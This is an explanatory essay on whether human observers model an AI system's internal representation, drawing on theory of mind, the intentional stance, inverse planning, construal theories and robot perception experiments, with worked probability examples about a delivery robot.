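# Do People Model an AI System's Internal Representation When They Interpret Its Actions?

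## What it means to model a machine's representation

Theory of mind is the ability to explain and predict an agent's behaviour by attributing mental states to it. Psychologists studied it first in chimpanzees and then in children, and people now also apply it to robots, image classifiers and language models. But an AI system may not represent a situation as a person does. It may lack a category that every adult has, or respond to a detail that no person would notice. Someone watching the system can try to work out how it represents the situation, assume that it represents the situation as they do, or ignore its representation and rely on its past behaviour.

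A delivery robot in an office corridor stops at the edge of a pillar's shadow, although nothing blocks its way. A person walking behind it might think that its software registered the shadow as an obstacle, that it is following a rule, such as waiting there until a lift arrives, or that it has broken down. Depending on the explanation they choose, they could switch on a lamp, wait, or call a technician.

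### Goals, beliefs, percepts and categories

"It thinks something is in the way" attributes several things to the robot at once. Its goal is to bring a parcel to the far end of the corridor. Its percept is a dark region with a sharp edge, two metres ahead. It places that region in a category, perhaps "obstacle", and from the percept and the category together it forms the belief that the way is blocked. An observer can get the goal and the percept right and still mispredict what the robot will do, by assuming it has a category "shadow" when its software distinguishes only free floor from everything else.

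A representation, in this sense, is the way an agent encodes a situation, meaning which objects, features and categories it distinguishes. It differs from a reward function, which describes numerically what an agent is trying to achieve. Suppose the robot loses 100 points for hitting something and 3 points for stopping to ask for help. If it gives the dark patch a probability *p* of being an obstacle, it loses 100 × *p* points on average by driving on, so it does better to stop whenever *p* is above 0.03. An observer who knows both penalties but thinks the floor is obviously clear will set *p* at zero and expect the robot to drive on. To predict what the robot will do, the observer needs to know how it represents the patch as well as its reward function.

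The classic test of theory of mind covers only part of what it means to model a machine's representation. Jung (2026), in *Beyond Theory of Mind in Robotics*, calls the false-belief task the canonical measure of theory of mind. In this task, which Wimmer and Perner introduced in 1983, a child watches one character put an object somewhere and leave, then watches a second character move it. The child has to say where the first character will look. To pass, the child must set aside their own knowledge of where the object is. But the child and the character agree about what the object is and what counts as a hiding place, while a robot and its observer may disagree even about those.

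Much of the research on "theory of mind" and AI tests whether a language model has the ability itself, rather than whether people use it to interpret the model. In *When Researchers Say Mental Model/Theory of Mind of AI*, Yin, Zahmat Doost and colleagues (2025) argue that such tests measure how well a model reproduces human answers, and that researchers should study the interaction between person and machine. They cite an experiment by Zhang and colleagues in which a team's performance depended on how well the human understood the AI teammate, while the AI's own theory of mind made no significant difference.

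### Three strategies and a test

In behavioural prediction, an observer relies on regularities in the robot's past behaviour and assumes nothing about its representation. If the robot has stopped by the pillar on each of the last four afternoons, it will probably stop there tomorrow.

Projection means predicting what a robot will do by assuming that it perceives, judges or chooses as people do, or as the observer does. For example, an observer sees a shadow on a clear floor, assumes the robot does too, and expects it to keep rolling. When it stops, they look for the cause in a rule or a fault, not in what the robot perceived.

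In representation inference the observer works out the robot's encoding from evidence, allowing that it may differ from their own. (Cognitive scientists have formal models of how such an inference could run.) Here the observer might conclude that the robot treats any dark patch as an obstacle. The strategies then give different forecasts for new situations:

| New situation | Behavioural prediction, having learned "it stops by the pillar" | Projection | Representation inference, having concluded "dark patches count as obstacles" |
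|---|---|---|---|
| Same spot, shadow gone | Stops | Drives on | Drives on |
| Shadow in another corridor | Drives on | Drives on | Stops |
| Thin black mat in another corridor | Drives on | Drives on | Stops |
| Large dark box by the pillar | Stops | Stops | Stops |

An observer can correctly predict that the robot will stop at the box using either projection or representation inference, so the prediction doesn't show which one they used. The two strategies give different predictions only at the shadow and the mat in the other corridor, where the robot's encoding differs from the observer's own. An experiment can therefore distinguish them only if it includes cases like these, however accurate its participants are elsewhere.

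Even then, a correct answer does not prove that an observer is modeling the robot's representation. An observer who has noticed that the robot "stops at dark patches" can match the last column without considering what the robot perceives. To rule this out, a researcher has to ask about something the record does not cover, such as where the robot's map will show obstacles after a drive through the building. An observer can also infer a representation but get it wrong, for example by deciding that the robot takes the shadow for a hole in the floor. A simple score would group that person with someone who projects.

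### The intentional stance

In the best-known account of how people predict agents, the philosopher Daniel Dennett describes three "stances". From the physical stance, an observer predicts a thing from its physical state. For example, a robot with a flat battery won't move. From the design stance, they predict it from what its makers built it to do. From the intentional stance, they treat it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. In *Precis of the intentional stance*, Dennett (1988) calls any system that people can predict this way an intentional system, "whatever its innards".

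Datteri (2026), in *The Attribution of Rationality to Robots*, quotes Dennett's steps for predicting an object's behaviour and applies them to a robotic vacuum cleaner. The observer first decides to treat the object as rational, then works out "what beliefs that agent ought to have, given its place in the world", then works out its desires, and finally predicts that it will act on its beliefs to further its goals. When the cleaner's battery light comes on and it turns towards the kitchen, the observer supposes that it believes its charge is low and the docking station is in the kitchen, and that it wants to recharge.

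Representation matters to the intentional stance when the observer attributes beliefs to the system. Dennett says that these beliefs should fit the system's perceptual capacities, and an observer who knows those capacities can follow this advice. An observer who doesn't know them is likely to project their own view of the room onto the system. Evidence that people take the intentional stance towards a robot therefore doesn't show whether they model its representation or project their own.

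Datteri complains that research on robots neglects the role of rationality. A person may attribute beliefs and desires to the robot cleaner but link them to its movements by a simple regularity, without judging what would be sensible. For example, if it wants to recharge and believes the dock is in some room, it turns towards that room. Conversely, the psychologist John Anderson's "rational analysis" predicts behaviour as the best response to an environment and makes no claim about mental states. But one of its steps is to describe the environment by the features accessible to the system, rather than from the observer's point of view, so someone applying it to a robot must still ask what the robot registers.

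Datteri points to a 1995 experiment by Gergely and colleagues as a model for testing whether people attribute rationality. Twelve-month-old infants watched a ball curve around an obstacle to reach a target. Once the obstacle was gone, they were more surprised when the ball took the same curved path than when it went straight. But the obstacle had been equally visible to everyone, so infants would react the same way if they simply assumed that the ball "saw" the scene as they did. A version of the experiment with robots would need an obstacle that only the robot or only the observer detects.

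### Folk psychology and folk cognitive science

People can model a machine's inner workings with or without attributing beliefs and desires to it. *Mentalistic stances towards AI systems* (Larghi and Datteri, 2024) describes two styles of modelling. In its example, John asks a smart speaker for Rihanna's "Umbrella" and hears Bob Dylan's "Visions of Johanna". In the folk-psychological style, John supposes that the speaker believed he wanted the Dylan song. In the style they call folk-cognitivist, he supposes that a microphone stored the sound, one module turned it into text, another searched for the song, and an error occurred at one of these stages. Larghi and Datteri class this second model as mentalistic too, even though it mentions no beliefs or desires, because it describes modules that process representations, much as cognitive science describes the human mind.

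Larghi and Datteri distinguish folk-cognitivist modeling from Dennett's design stance. They argue that in Dennett's scheme only the intentional stance ascribes states that are *about* something, and an internal representation of a spoken request is about that request. They add that the design stance centers on what a part is for, whereas a folk-cognitivist model can consist of input-output regularities alone. They admit that the boundary between the two needs more work.

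There is limited evidence on whether ordinary people think this way. RobotiCSS Lab, Datteri's research group in Milan, reports from a qualitative study that people sometimes explain robots in terms of internal maps, mental algorithms and cognitive processes. A companion piece, Larghi and Datteri's *Mentalistic stances towards robots* (2024), draws on explanations of robot behaviour from a project with children. Such explanations show that people can use this vocabulary, but not that using it improves their predictions.

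Either style can go with either strategy, although representation inference seems to fit the folk-cognitivist style more naturally. Someone who says "It thinks the shadow is a wall" is using folk psychology, but attributes to the machine a representation that differs from their own. Someone who says "The vision module recognises the shadow and the planner decides to wait" is using the folk-cognitivist style, but assumes that the modules output human categories.

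A low (mechanistic) score on the InStance test, the field's main measuring instrument, could come from a person who thinks hard about the robot's representation. *Do We Adopt the Intentional Stance Toward Humanoid Robots?* (Marchesi, Ghiglino and colleagues, 2019) introduced this questionnaire, which uses 34 photographed scenes with the humanoid robot iCub. For each scene, participants move a slider between a mentalistic and a mechanistic description, and their answers leaned somewhat towards the mechanistic side overall. In one scene, iCub looks at a ball on a table that also holds a cube and a pyramid. "iCub likes round objects" counts as mentalistic and "iCub categorises objects by their shape" as mechanistic, yet only the second describes how the robot encodes the scene. Datteri makes a similar point about the item "iCub tracked the girl's hand movements", since tracking implies an internal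 representation of the hand.

Wording may also influence how people describe a machine. *A Mentalistic Interface for Probing Folk-Psychological Attribution to Non-Humanoid Robots* (Pisaneschi, Serio and colleagues, 2026) presents a platform for studying this, in which a simulated robot's behaviour stays the same while a language model explains it in terms of mental states, purposes or mechanisms.

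### Reading an action as automatic

Perhaps people often attribute no mental state at all. In *The Detection of Automatic Behavior in Other People* (2024), the psychologists Ullman and Bass argued that observers often see an action as scripted, with no goal or belief behind it. When a barista asks about milk, for example, the customer does not usually wonder about the barista's inner life. Ullman and Bass asked 2,962 US adults what share of their interactions over the past week had involved automatic behaviour by the other person. The average was 44.5%, though answers clustered around 30% and 70%. In a second study, participants watched short clips from a set of 90 and rated the speakers. Those who judged how automatic a speaker seemed took about 5.6 seconds, roughly as long as others took to judge likability. They also agreed closely, with the average ratings from random halves of the group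 correlating at 0.94.

All of this evidence is about people judging other people, and the weekly figure relies on memory. Applying it to machines is a conjecture, though a natural one, since one participant compared a boss who says the same thing every day to a machine. Ullman and Bass think a separate mental faculty most likely handles scripted behaviour, and they mention a "theory of machines". They also consider that people might understand someone else's script by running their own, which would be a kind of projection.

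One objection is that the barista may follow the script because they want to do the job well, which is a mental state. Ullman and Bass reply that their data cannot rule this out, but that this explanation adds mental states that the customer's reasoning does not seem to need. A stronger objection comes from the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn, whom Datteri quotes against behaviourism. What counts as the stimulus for a habit depends on how the person interprets the situation. A pedestrian who sees a car crash will respond differently if they take it for an accident than if they take it for a rehearsal for a television show. The robot's script may be as simple as "stop at obstacles", but the robot will stop at whatever it registers as an obstacle. An observer who sees the stop as automatic does not need to attribute goals and beliefs to the robot, but to predict the next stop they still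 need to know how the robot categorises things, or have a long record of its earlier stops.

Zawidzki (2013), in *Commentary on Butterfill and Apperly's "How to Construct a Minimal Theory of Mind?"*, had already objected that researchers present a false choice when they classify every interpreter as either having a full theory of mind or merely generalising over behaviour. An observer who knows which patches stop the robot, but has no view on whether it believes anything, fits neither category well.

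### The case against theory of mind in robotics

Jung goes further and questions the textbook account of how people understand each other. In that account, when one person waves to another in a hallway, the other sees a movement, infers an intention to greet, and waves back. This account assumes, according to Jung, that meaning passes from hidden states into behaviour, that understanding is inference, and that a passive onlooker has everything needed to make that inference. Drawing on close studies of conversation, Jung argues that a wave becomes a greeting through the way the other person responds to it. Jung concludes that robots should learn to keep an exchange going and repair it when it goes wrong, and that people will come to understand robots by interacting with them. Jung does not reject theory of mind and credits it with major advances, but argues that it covers only some situations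 and that robotics will plateau if it builds on nothing else.

The paper *Beyond 'Interaction'* answers an earlier version of this view, put forward by philosophers such as Shaun Gallagher. It accepts that experiments with passive onlookers need to be supplemented with interactive ones, but questions the further claim that people use fundamentally different mental processes when they interact than when they watch. People also have to make some predictions before any interaction, as in Datteri's example of a pedestrian who must decide whether to step in front of an approaching autonomous car. Part of Jung's proposal fits representation inference rather well. Jung wants robots to treat their own actions as probes, and a person can do the same by switching on the corridor lamp and seeing whether the robot moves.

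Elmadagli and Renoux (2026) argue that social robotics should abandon the concept because it takes one kind of human mind as the norm. Their criticism applies most strongly to projection, which makes the observer's own way of seeing the standard for every other agent. It applies less to a strategy that starts by allowing that other agents may see things differently.

### Whether the machine really has a mind

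Even if "it takes the shadow for an obstacle" predicts the robot perfectly, it does not follow that the robot has beliefs. In a passage that Stephen Stich quotes in *Dennett on Intentional Systems*, Dennett says that whether something is an intentional system is "settled pragmatically, without reference to whether the object really has beliefs". However, *Grokking the Intentional Stance*, an online summary of his position, quotes him calling belief "a perfectly objective phenomenon", though one that an observer can discern only by adopting the predictive strategy.

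The philosopher Jerry Fodor argued that we can predict people from their beliefs and desires because these exist as structures in the brain. In *Three frameworks for AI mentality*, Shevlin (2026) considers whether this argument extends to language models, which people often predict well by treating them as helpful assistants with aims and opinions. On Fodor's own view it need not, because real beliefs require a particular internal structure, and a system without it could behave just as predictably. Readers also predict characters in novels without supposing that the characters have minds. Shevlin thinks the comparison with fiction is incomplete, since a novel has an author whose mind explains the character's consistency. Shevlin is also open to attributing beliefs to language models in a limited, graded way. The forum essay *The Intentional Stance, LLMs Edition* defends the intentional stance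 as the best available tool for explaining these models, which one can accept without deciding whether they really have beliefs.

Ordinary people also seem able to separate the issues. Thellman, Bergsten and colleagues (2026), in *Realist, Anti-realist, or Agnostic?*, asked 66 Swedish speakers whether today's robots have thoughts and intentions. About 71% said that robots lack them, 24% did not know, and three people said that robots have them. The share who denied it fell to about 52% for robots in principle, including future ones. This was a pilot with a convenience sample, and participants did not predict a robot's behaviour. Someone who denies that the delivery robot thinks may still expect it to stop at the next shadow, and may have worked out why.

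## Inferring a representation from actions

An observer has to infer how a robot represents the floor by reasoning backwards from its stops and turns to what would have caused them. Cognitive scientists have a formal account of this reasoning, called inverse planning. They first used it to explain how people infer goals, then beliefs, and later the simplified representations that people plan with. In nearly all the experiments supporting this account, participants thought they were watching people.

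### From actions to goals

Suppose a robot can reach the kitchen in four moves through a gap in a wall or in six moves around the wall. It can reach the storeroom in six moves through the gap or in four around the wall. An observer sees the robot set off around the wall and wonders which room it is heading for.

They begin with a prior probability for each goal, here one half. For each goal they then work out how a sensible robot would travel. No agent is perfectly efficient, so the model lets it take the worse route sometimes. It chooses a route with probability proportional to exp(β × value), where the value is minus the number of moves and β sets how reliably it picks the better route. With β = 1, a robot bound for the kitchen goes around the wall 12% of the time, and one bound for the storeroom does so 88% of the time. The observer then applies Bayes' rule:

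P(goal | actions, environment) ∝ P(actions | goal, environment) × P(goal | environment)

The sign ∝ means "is proportional to", so the observer divides each goal's value by the total over all goals to get probabilities. The kitchen's probability is 0.12. To predict the next move, the observer predicts what the robot would do under each goal and averages these predictions, weighting each goal by its new probability.

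Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum compared this model with people's judgments in *Action understanding as inverse planning* (2009). Sixteen participants watched 99 short animations of a dot moving through a maze and rated how likely it was to be heading for each of three goals. When the dot went around a wall instead of through a gap in it, participants judged a goal directly beyond the gap to be less likely, as the model predicted. The version of the model that best fit the participants' ratings allowed the dot to change its goal along the way.

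The cover story described the dots as intelligent aliens, so the actors were not human. But participants did not have to infer how an alien represented a gap, because they already knew from the cover story that the aliens could pass through gaps but not walls. The model also assumed that the aliens saw the whole maze.

Inverse planning is still widely used. *Inverse planning of social interactions in relationships* (2026) calls it a standard model of theory of mind and extends it to how two people's relationship shapes what they do together. *AutoToM* (2025) automates it so that software can infer mental states.

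### Letting the actor be wrong

Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues (2017), in *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing*, studied how people infer beliefs and percepts, as well as desires, from actions. In their main scenario, a student looking for lunch can see a Korean food truck near the office. The student walks past it, looks behind a building, finds a Lebanese truck there and comes back to the Korean one. Participants concluded that the student wanted Mexican food most and had expected to find a Mexican truck behind the building, although none appears in the scene.

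The model reaches the same conclusion by multiplying three probabilities: that the student would see a particular thing from a particular spot, that seeing it would change the student's beliefs in a particular way, and that someone with those beliefs and desires would take the steps the student took. It weights the product by how likely each combination of beliefs, desires and truck positions was at the start.

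Sixteen participants judged 73 of these scenarios. The model's predictions correlated at 0.91 with their average ratings of desires and at 0.78 with their ratings of beliefs. In a version where the student always knew where the trucks were, the correlations were 0.72 for desires and about zero for beliefs, so participants were clearly not just assuming that the student knew what they knew.

It is less clear that participants' reasoning worked the way the model does. A simple rule that based ratings directly on movement towards a truck predicted belief ratings (0.77) almost as well as the full model, though it did worse on desire ratings (0.62). The full model's advantage was clearer in a second experiment, where participants had to infer the location of hidden food carts from someone's path. The full model scored 0.91 and the rule 0.61.

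Even the full model assumes that actors register everything in their line of sight, and it lets them differ only in what they have seen and what they expected beforehand. The delivery robot that stops at a shadow has a clear view of it. An observer who misinterprets the stop is wrong about what the robot takes the dark patch to be, which the model does not let vary between actors.

### How people simplify a task

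An actor can also see something and still leave it out of the plan. In *People construct simplified mental representations to plan*, Ho, Abel and colleagues (2021) use the term "construal" for the simplified version of a task that someone plans with. For example, a person pulling a coffee table might think about the table and forget the couch behind them.

In their theory, value-guided construal, a construal *c* is a set of cause-and-effect relations, such as "this obstacle blocks movement". The planner finds the best plan, π_c, for a world that contains only those relations, then carries it out in the real one. The value of representing the task in this way is

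VOR(c) = U(π_c) − |c|

where U(π_c) is how well the plan turns out in reality and |c| is the number of relations in the construal. For example, if overlooking an obstacle would add five moves to the route, then attending to it gains five and costs one, so a good planner includes it. An obstacle in a far corner that affects no sensible route gains nothing and still costs one, so the planner leaves it out.

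To test this, Ho and colleagues had 161 people steer a dot through twelve mazes, each with a different arrangement of seven obstacles, then asked how aware they had been of each obstacle. People reported more awareness of the obstacles that, according to the theory, they should include in their representation of the maze. Another 78 people solved mazes in which some obstacles mattered to the plan but were far from the best route, then had to recall where obstacles had been. The theory also predicted what they remembered. It still helped to explain the results after the researchers accounted for what people remember when they only look at a maze, or follow a trail of breadcrumbs through it without planning.

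These participants were planning, not interpreting anyone else's actions. The theory is useful to an observer because it gives a forward model, an account of which details a person is likely to have left out.

Chen, Cheyette and colleagues (2026) propose a different theory in *"Just in Time" World Modeling Supports Human Planning and Reasoning*. They point out a paradox in choosing a construal by its value. To find the value of including an obstacle, a planner would first have to plan with it, which is more work than including everything from the start. Ho and colleagues had said that their procedure was not meant to describe the mental process. In the "just in time" model, people imagine moving along a route, look a little way ahead, and add an obstacle only when they are about to run into it. They may later forget it.

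Chen and colleagues reanalysed Ho and colleagues' data. In two experiments where people had to uncover obstacles with a mouse, Chen and colleagues' just-in-time model correlated with what people uncovered at 0.88 and 0.95, compared with 0.65 and 0.74 for value-guided construal. They also built scenes for which the two theories make different predictions. People predicted where a falling ball would land, then tried to recall the objects in its way. Some objects deflected the ball without changing where it ended up, so under value-guided construal people should ignore them, but people remembered them well. In this experiment, the just-in-time model correlated with memory at 0.84 and value-guided construal at −0.65.

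The choice of theory affects what an observer should infer. If an obstacle blocks a route the actor never tried, the actor probably represented it under value-guided construal, because it affects which route is best, but probably did not under the just-in-time model.

Both theories describe people, who leave out details to save effort. A robot may instead lack a detail because its sensor does not register it or because its makers never gave it a category for that detail. The construals in Ho and colleagues' theory are also subsets of the relations that hold in the task, so they cannot include an obstacle that does not exist. The robot at the shadow has such an obstacle in its map. An observer who expects a robot to overlook only what a busy person would is still projecting human thinking onto it.

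### Inferring the goal and the construal together

Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023), in *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment*, combined construals with inverse planning. They start from inverse reinforcement learning, in which an algorithm watches someone's path and infers their reward function, *R*. The standard method assumes that the actor planned with the real dynamics of the task, *T*, which give the probability of each outcome after each action. Rane and colleagues allow the actor to have planned with construed dynamics, T̃, and infer both at once:

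P(R, T̃ | path) ∝ P(path | R, T̃) × P(R, T̃)

The observer computes P(path | R, T̃) by estimating how likely an agent would be to take each step of the path if it had reward function *R* and planned as though the world worked according to T̃, then multiplying these probabilities. P(R, T̃) is the prior probability of each pair. Rane and colleagues want AI systems to understand people's concepts, so in their work the machine observes and a person acts, but the formula also works when a person observes a machine.

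For example, a robot can go to destination A or B, and an observer assigns a probability of 0.5 to each preference. On the first trip, A is behind a glass door, and the robot goes to B. On the second, the way to A is open, and the robot goes to A. B is easy to reach on both trips.

The observer's prior that the robot treats the glass door as a passage is 0.8. They assume that it goes to the destination it prefers with probability 0.95 if it thinks it can get there. If it prefers A but does not see the passage, it goes to B with probability 0.95. There are four combinations to compare:

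| Preference and representation | Prior | Goes to B when A is behind the door | Goes to A when the way is open | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prefers A, sees the passage | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.01900 |
| Prefers A, does not see the passage | 0.10 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.09025 |
| Prefers B, sees the passage | 0.40 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.01900 |
| Prefers B, does not see the passage | 0.10 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.00475 |

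The products add up to 0.133. The two rows in which the robot prefers A make up 0.82 of that total, and the two in which it does not see the passage make up 0.71. An observer who ignores representation uses only the first and third rows. For this observer, the trips cancel out, and the probability that the robot prefers A returns to its starting value of 0.50.

That observer is projecting. They can see that the door is a way through, so they assume the robot can too, which amounts to raising the prior from 0.8 to 1. A prior of 0.95 has nearly the same effect. After the same two trips, the observer gives a probability of 0.66 to "prefers A" and 0.34 to "does not see the passage". So how well someone interprets the robot's actions depends a good deal on how willing they were, before it moved, to suppose that it might not see what they see.

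For a third trip with A behind the glass door again, the observer who infers both gives B a probability of 0.82, and the one who projects gives it 0.50. But someone who only remembers what the robot did last time would also expect B, so a correct prediction would not show that an observer had inferred anything about the door.

### The cost of ignoring construals

Rane and colleagues also give a mathematical limit on the harm that comes from ignoring construals. It comes from Viano, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning under Transition Dynamics Mismatch*, who studied a learner that copies an expert whose environment works differently, such as a self-driving car that learns from a car with other technical characteristics. In Rane and colleagues' version, one learner takes the actor's construal into account and the other does not. The difference in how much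 reward their plans earn on the real task is at most

γ × R_max / (1 − γ)² × D

Here R_max is the largest reward or penalty at any step. The discount rate, γ, determines how much a reward counts if it comes one step later. *D* is the largest difference between the construed and real dynamics at any point, and ranges from 0 to 2.

This is an upper bound, so the actual loss could be small or zero. Viano and colleagues show that the bound is tight, meaning that no smaller bound of this form would hold in every case. This result does not show how large the loss is in a typical case.

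In a simple maze, the limit gives very little information. If γ is 0.9 and rewards lie between −1 and 1, every plan's total reward lies between −10 and 10, so two plans can differ by at most 20. If the actor mistakes one passable square for a wall, stepping towards that square always succeeds in reality but always fails in the construal, so *D* is 2. The formula then gives a limit of 180, nine times the largest possible difference. With these values of γ and the rewards, the limit is below 20, and so rules something out, only when *D* is below about 0.22.

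The limit also concerns how well a learner would do by acting on what it inferred. It does not measure how wrong the inferred reward function is, or how badly the learner would predict the actor's next move, which is what someone watching a robot usually wants to know. Rane and colleagues' simulations and their experiment with people are better evidence that ignoring construals leads observers to wrong conclusions.

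### The maze experiment

Each maze in the experiment had a pink goal, a yellow goal, and dark blue blocks, each three squares by three, that obstructed the way. Some blocks contained a light blue square, called a notch, that a traveller could walk through. Rane and colleagues simulated four travellers, one for each combination of preferred goal (pink or yellow) and understanding of the blocks (knowing about the notches or treating every block as solid). They recorded each traveller's path through three mazes.

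The hard case is the traveller who prefers pink and does not know about notches. In one maze, the traveller can reach the pink goal without using a notch, and goes there. In the other two, the only way to the pink goal is through a notch, so the traveller goes to yellow. A standard algorithm that infers only rewards selected yellow, with confidence, as this traveller's preferred goal. The joint algorithm, which also infers the construal, correctly selected pink.

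A hundred people then watched the same paths. For each traveller they answered true or false to two questions: whether the traveller realised that they could walk through notches, and whether they preferred the pink goal to the yellow one. These are the shares who got the preference right:

| Traveller | Correct |
|---|---|
| Knows about notches, prefers pink | 99% |
| Does not know about notches, prefers pink | 70% |
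| Knows about notches, prefers yellow | 98% |
| Does not know about notches, prefers yellow | 98% |

Rane and colleagues conclude that people reason about each other's concepts when they infer each other's goals. Only the second row tests this properly, because the other three travellers could reach the goal they preferred. Guessing would give 50%, so 70% is good evidence that many participants took the notches into account, although with a hundred people the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 60% to 78%. Three in ten gave the answer expected from someone who ignored the construal and went by the number of visits.

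The participants also had a lot of help. They read in the instructions that notches "can be hard to see" and that travellers might not be paying attention to them. They also read that each person always picks their preferred goal if they think it is accessible, and that the pink goal may seem inaccessible to someone who misses the notches. This gave participants both of the possible representations and the rule that connects them to behaviour. The question about notches then reminded them of this for every traveller. The experiment shows that people can carry out the inference when they are given the hypotheses. It does not show whether they would come up with the hypotheses themselves, as an observer of the delivery robot would have to.

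People's answers about preferences correlated at 0.970 with those of the joint algorithm and at 0.757 with those of the reward-only algorithm. These figures appear to rest on only four points, one for each traveller, because the reported p-values of 0.029 and 0.242 are almost exactly one minus each correlation, which is what the usual test gives with four points. That is too few to show that one algorithm matches people better than the other, although the reward-only algorithm's confident mistake in the hard case does count against it.

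For AI systems, the most important limitation is that the study presented the travellers as people, with names like Janet and David. Participants could see that a pale square on a blue block is easy to miss, so they could get the hard case right by imagining missing it themselves. This kind of projection would fail for a robot that detects every notch but has no category for "passage". A version about machines would present the travellers as robots, leave out the hints, and ask where each one will go in a new maze.

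### When different explanations fit the same actions

Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum called inverse planning an "ill-posed" problem, meaning that the evidence alone does not settle the answer. Adding construals makes the problem harder. On its first trip, the robot went to B although A lay behind the glass door. It might have preferred B, or it might have preferred A and not seen the way through. The trip has a probability of 0.95 under either explanation, so it does not help the observer choose between them.

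More evidence of the same kind does not help either. Suppose the robot makes the first trip a hundred times and goes to B nearly every time. The observer can then rule out that the robot prefers A and sees the passage. The other three combinations explain the trips equally well, so their probabilities stay in the same ratio as their priors, 0.1 to 0.4 to 0.1. The observer therefore assigns a probability of 0.17 to "prefers A" and 0.33 to "does not see the passage", however many more such trips follow.

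To learn more, the observer has to see the robot in a different situation. Opening the way to A reveals the robot's preference, because the door no longer matters. To learn how the robot represents the door, someone could order it to go to A and watch what it does, because its goal is then known. The robot might still have changed its preference between the two trips or made a mistake on one of them. The glass-door calculation assumes that preferences stay fixed, so it leaves out the first possibility.

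*Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues, 2025) makes the problem easier by taking the reward function as given, then infers from a driver's behaviour what that driver tends to overlook. The first test used a small simulated world where a driver earns 100 points for reaching a goal and loses 10 for hitting a traffic cone and 100 for hitting a parked car. Ice carries no penalty, but a car on ice slides sideways 40% of the time. Each driver had its own bias towards noticing or ignoring cones, ice and parked cars.

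The researchers simulated 1,000 drivers and gave the method 125 drives from each. It recovered the biases for cones and ice fairly well, but biases for parked cars, the most dangerous objects, were the hardest to detect. Hitting a parked car is so dangerous that even a driver who tends to ignore them usually pays attention when it matters. Drivers with different biases then behave the same way, so the observer cannot tell them apart.

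Banerjee and colleagues tested whether an observer who ignores attention could explain a driver who keeps crossing ice by inferring that the driver likes ice. They fitted a reward-only model, which could add a bonus for driving on ice, to 100 drives from a driver who tended to overlook it. The resulting driver was more erratic than the original and sometimes failed to reach the goal. It also mostly avoided the second of two ice patches, while the original driver had used both about equally. In this scenario, liking ice and not noticing it led to different behaviour, but the researchers picked the scenario to make this point and tried only a few kinds of bonus.

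They then used a more realistic simulator with ten traffic scenes recorded on real roads. The method recovered the biases of 215 simulated drivers from 80 drives each, or about 12 minutes of driving. The drivers were artificial agents, so this is direct evidence that an AI system's actions can reveal what its internal representation leaves out. But the observer was also a program, and it had a list of the possible biases and a good model of how the drivers planned, which someone who sees a delivery robot pass twice a day does not have.

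### People watching a machine learn

The closest study with human observers and an AI actor appears to be *Can You See How I Learn?* (Hilpert, Hou and colleagues, 2025), which examined how people interpret a machine that is learning a task. In the first part, nine people watched a program learn to cross a grid of ice tiles without falling into holes, while answering questions such as what was going on "in the brain of the agent". Many of their comments were about what the program knew or remembered, but comments about what it perceived were too rare for the researchers to treat as a theme.

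Some observers also attributed goals to the program that it did not have. One said it wanted to reach the exit "as safely as possible", although its reward function did not include safety.

In the second part, 34 people watched videos of two simulated robots, one that cleaned a room and one that pushed a box of medicine across a table. After each video, they described the robot's goals and knowledge, and how they thought it learned and made decisions. Early on, some said the robot lacked knowledge or was still learning about its surroundings, but almost no one said this by the last videos. Their estimates of how much each robot had learned also matched its actual progress fairly well.

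So people attribute knowledge to a machine and revise those attributions as its behaviour changes. But Hilpert and colleagues asked participants directly in a questionnaire what knowledge the robot had, which invites this kind of answer. Participants also read a description of each robot's objectives and rewards beforehand, so they did not have to separate its goals from its representation. The researchers did not check whether participants' descriptions of the robot's knowledge were accurate or helped anyone predict what it would do next.

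One observer said of the cleaning robot, "it has learned what furniture is". The robot used tabular Q-learning, a simple method that stores a value for each possible move from each position in the room. A robot using this method can learn to avoid the square where a vase stands without having any category for vases or furniture. If someone moved the vase to another square, the observer would presumably expect the robot to steer around it, but the robot would drive into it until it had learned new values for that part of the room.

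## Judging what a robot can see and hear

Someone who expects a cleaning robot to steer around a vase assumes that the robot has detected it. It is hard to judge from the outside what a robot has detected. A robot that navigates by laser scanner may register a chair in a dark room but miss a glass door in daylight. Another may have cameras where a person has eyes, but a much narrower field of view than a person. To predict what either robot will do, an observer needs some idea of its perceptual beliefs, meaning what it takes to be true based on what it has sensed.

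Thellman and Ziemke, in *The Perceptual Belief Problem*, argue that judging what a robot perceives is a distinctive difficulty, because most people who deal with robots do not know how their sensors work. A person who misjudges what a robot has detected may step in front of it, expecting it to stop, or talk to it about an object it has not detected. Wang, Phatak and colleagues (2026), in *Indicating Robot Vision Capabilities with Augmented Reality*, describe an example from their group's earlier work. A robot is tidying the middle of a table when someone asks it to pass a cup from the far left. People see across more than 180 degrees, but the robot's camera covers less than 60, so it cannot see the cup. Participants assumed that it could and expected the robot to hand them the cup.

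### Predicting where a robot will point

*Do You See what I See?* (Thellman and Ziemke, 2020) adapted the false-belief task for adults, with Pepper, a humanoid robot about 1.2 metres tall, as the character who may not know that an object has moved. In the videos, an experimenter puts a ball in the left of two baskets, draws a curtain in front of the robot, and silently moves the ball to the right basket. The robot then has to point to the ball. Participants should expect it to raise the arm on the right if they think it saw the move, and the arm on the left if they think it did not.

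An eye tracker recorded whether participants glanced at one of the arms before it moved. People tend to look where they think something is about to happen, so participants did not have to say what they expected. Developmental psychologists have used the same method with two-year-olds. The maze experiment by Rane and colleagues asked participants outright what each traveller had noticed, whereas eye tracking has the advantage of measuring people's expectations without prompting them to think about what the robot can see. But anyone who doesn't glance at an arm in time provides no data.

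Thirty people watched a version with a blackout curtain, thirty watched one with a transparent shower curtain, and thirty watched one with the blackout curtain and containers whose lids made distinctive sounds. A person could tell from the sounds where the ball had gone.

| Situation | Would a person behind the curtain know about the move? | Participants who glanced at an arm in time | Of these, expected the robot to know |
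|---|---|---|---|
| Blackout curtain, silent move | No | 13 | 2 |
| Transparent curtain, silent move | Yes | 10 | 6 |
| Blackout curtain, noisy containers | Yes | 8 | 8 |

(For the noisy containers, the paper's results section has all eight participants looking at the left arm, which would mean that they expected the robot not to know. This seems to be a misprint, since the paper's reasoning and conclusion both require the right arm.)

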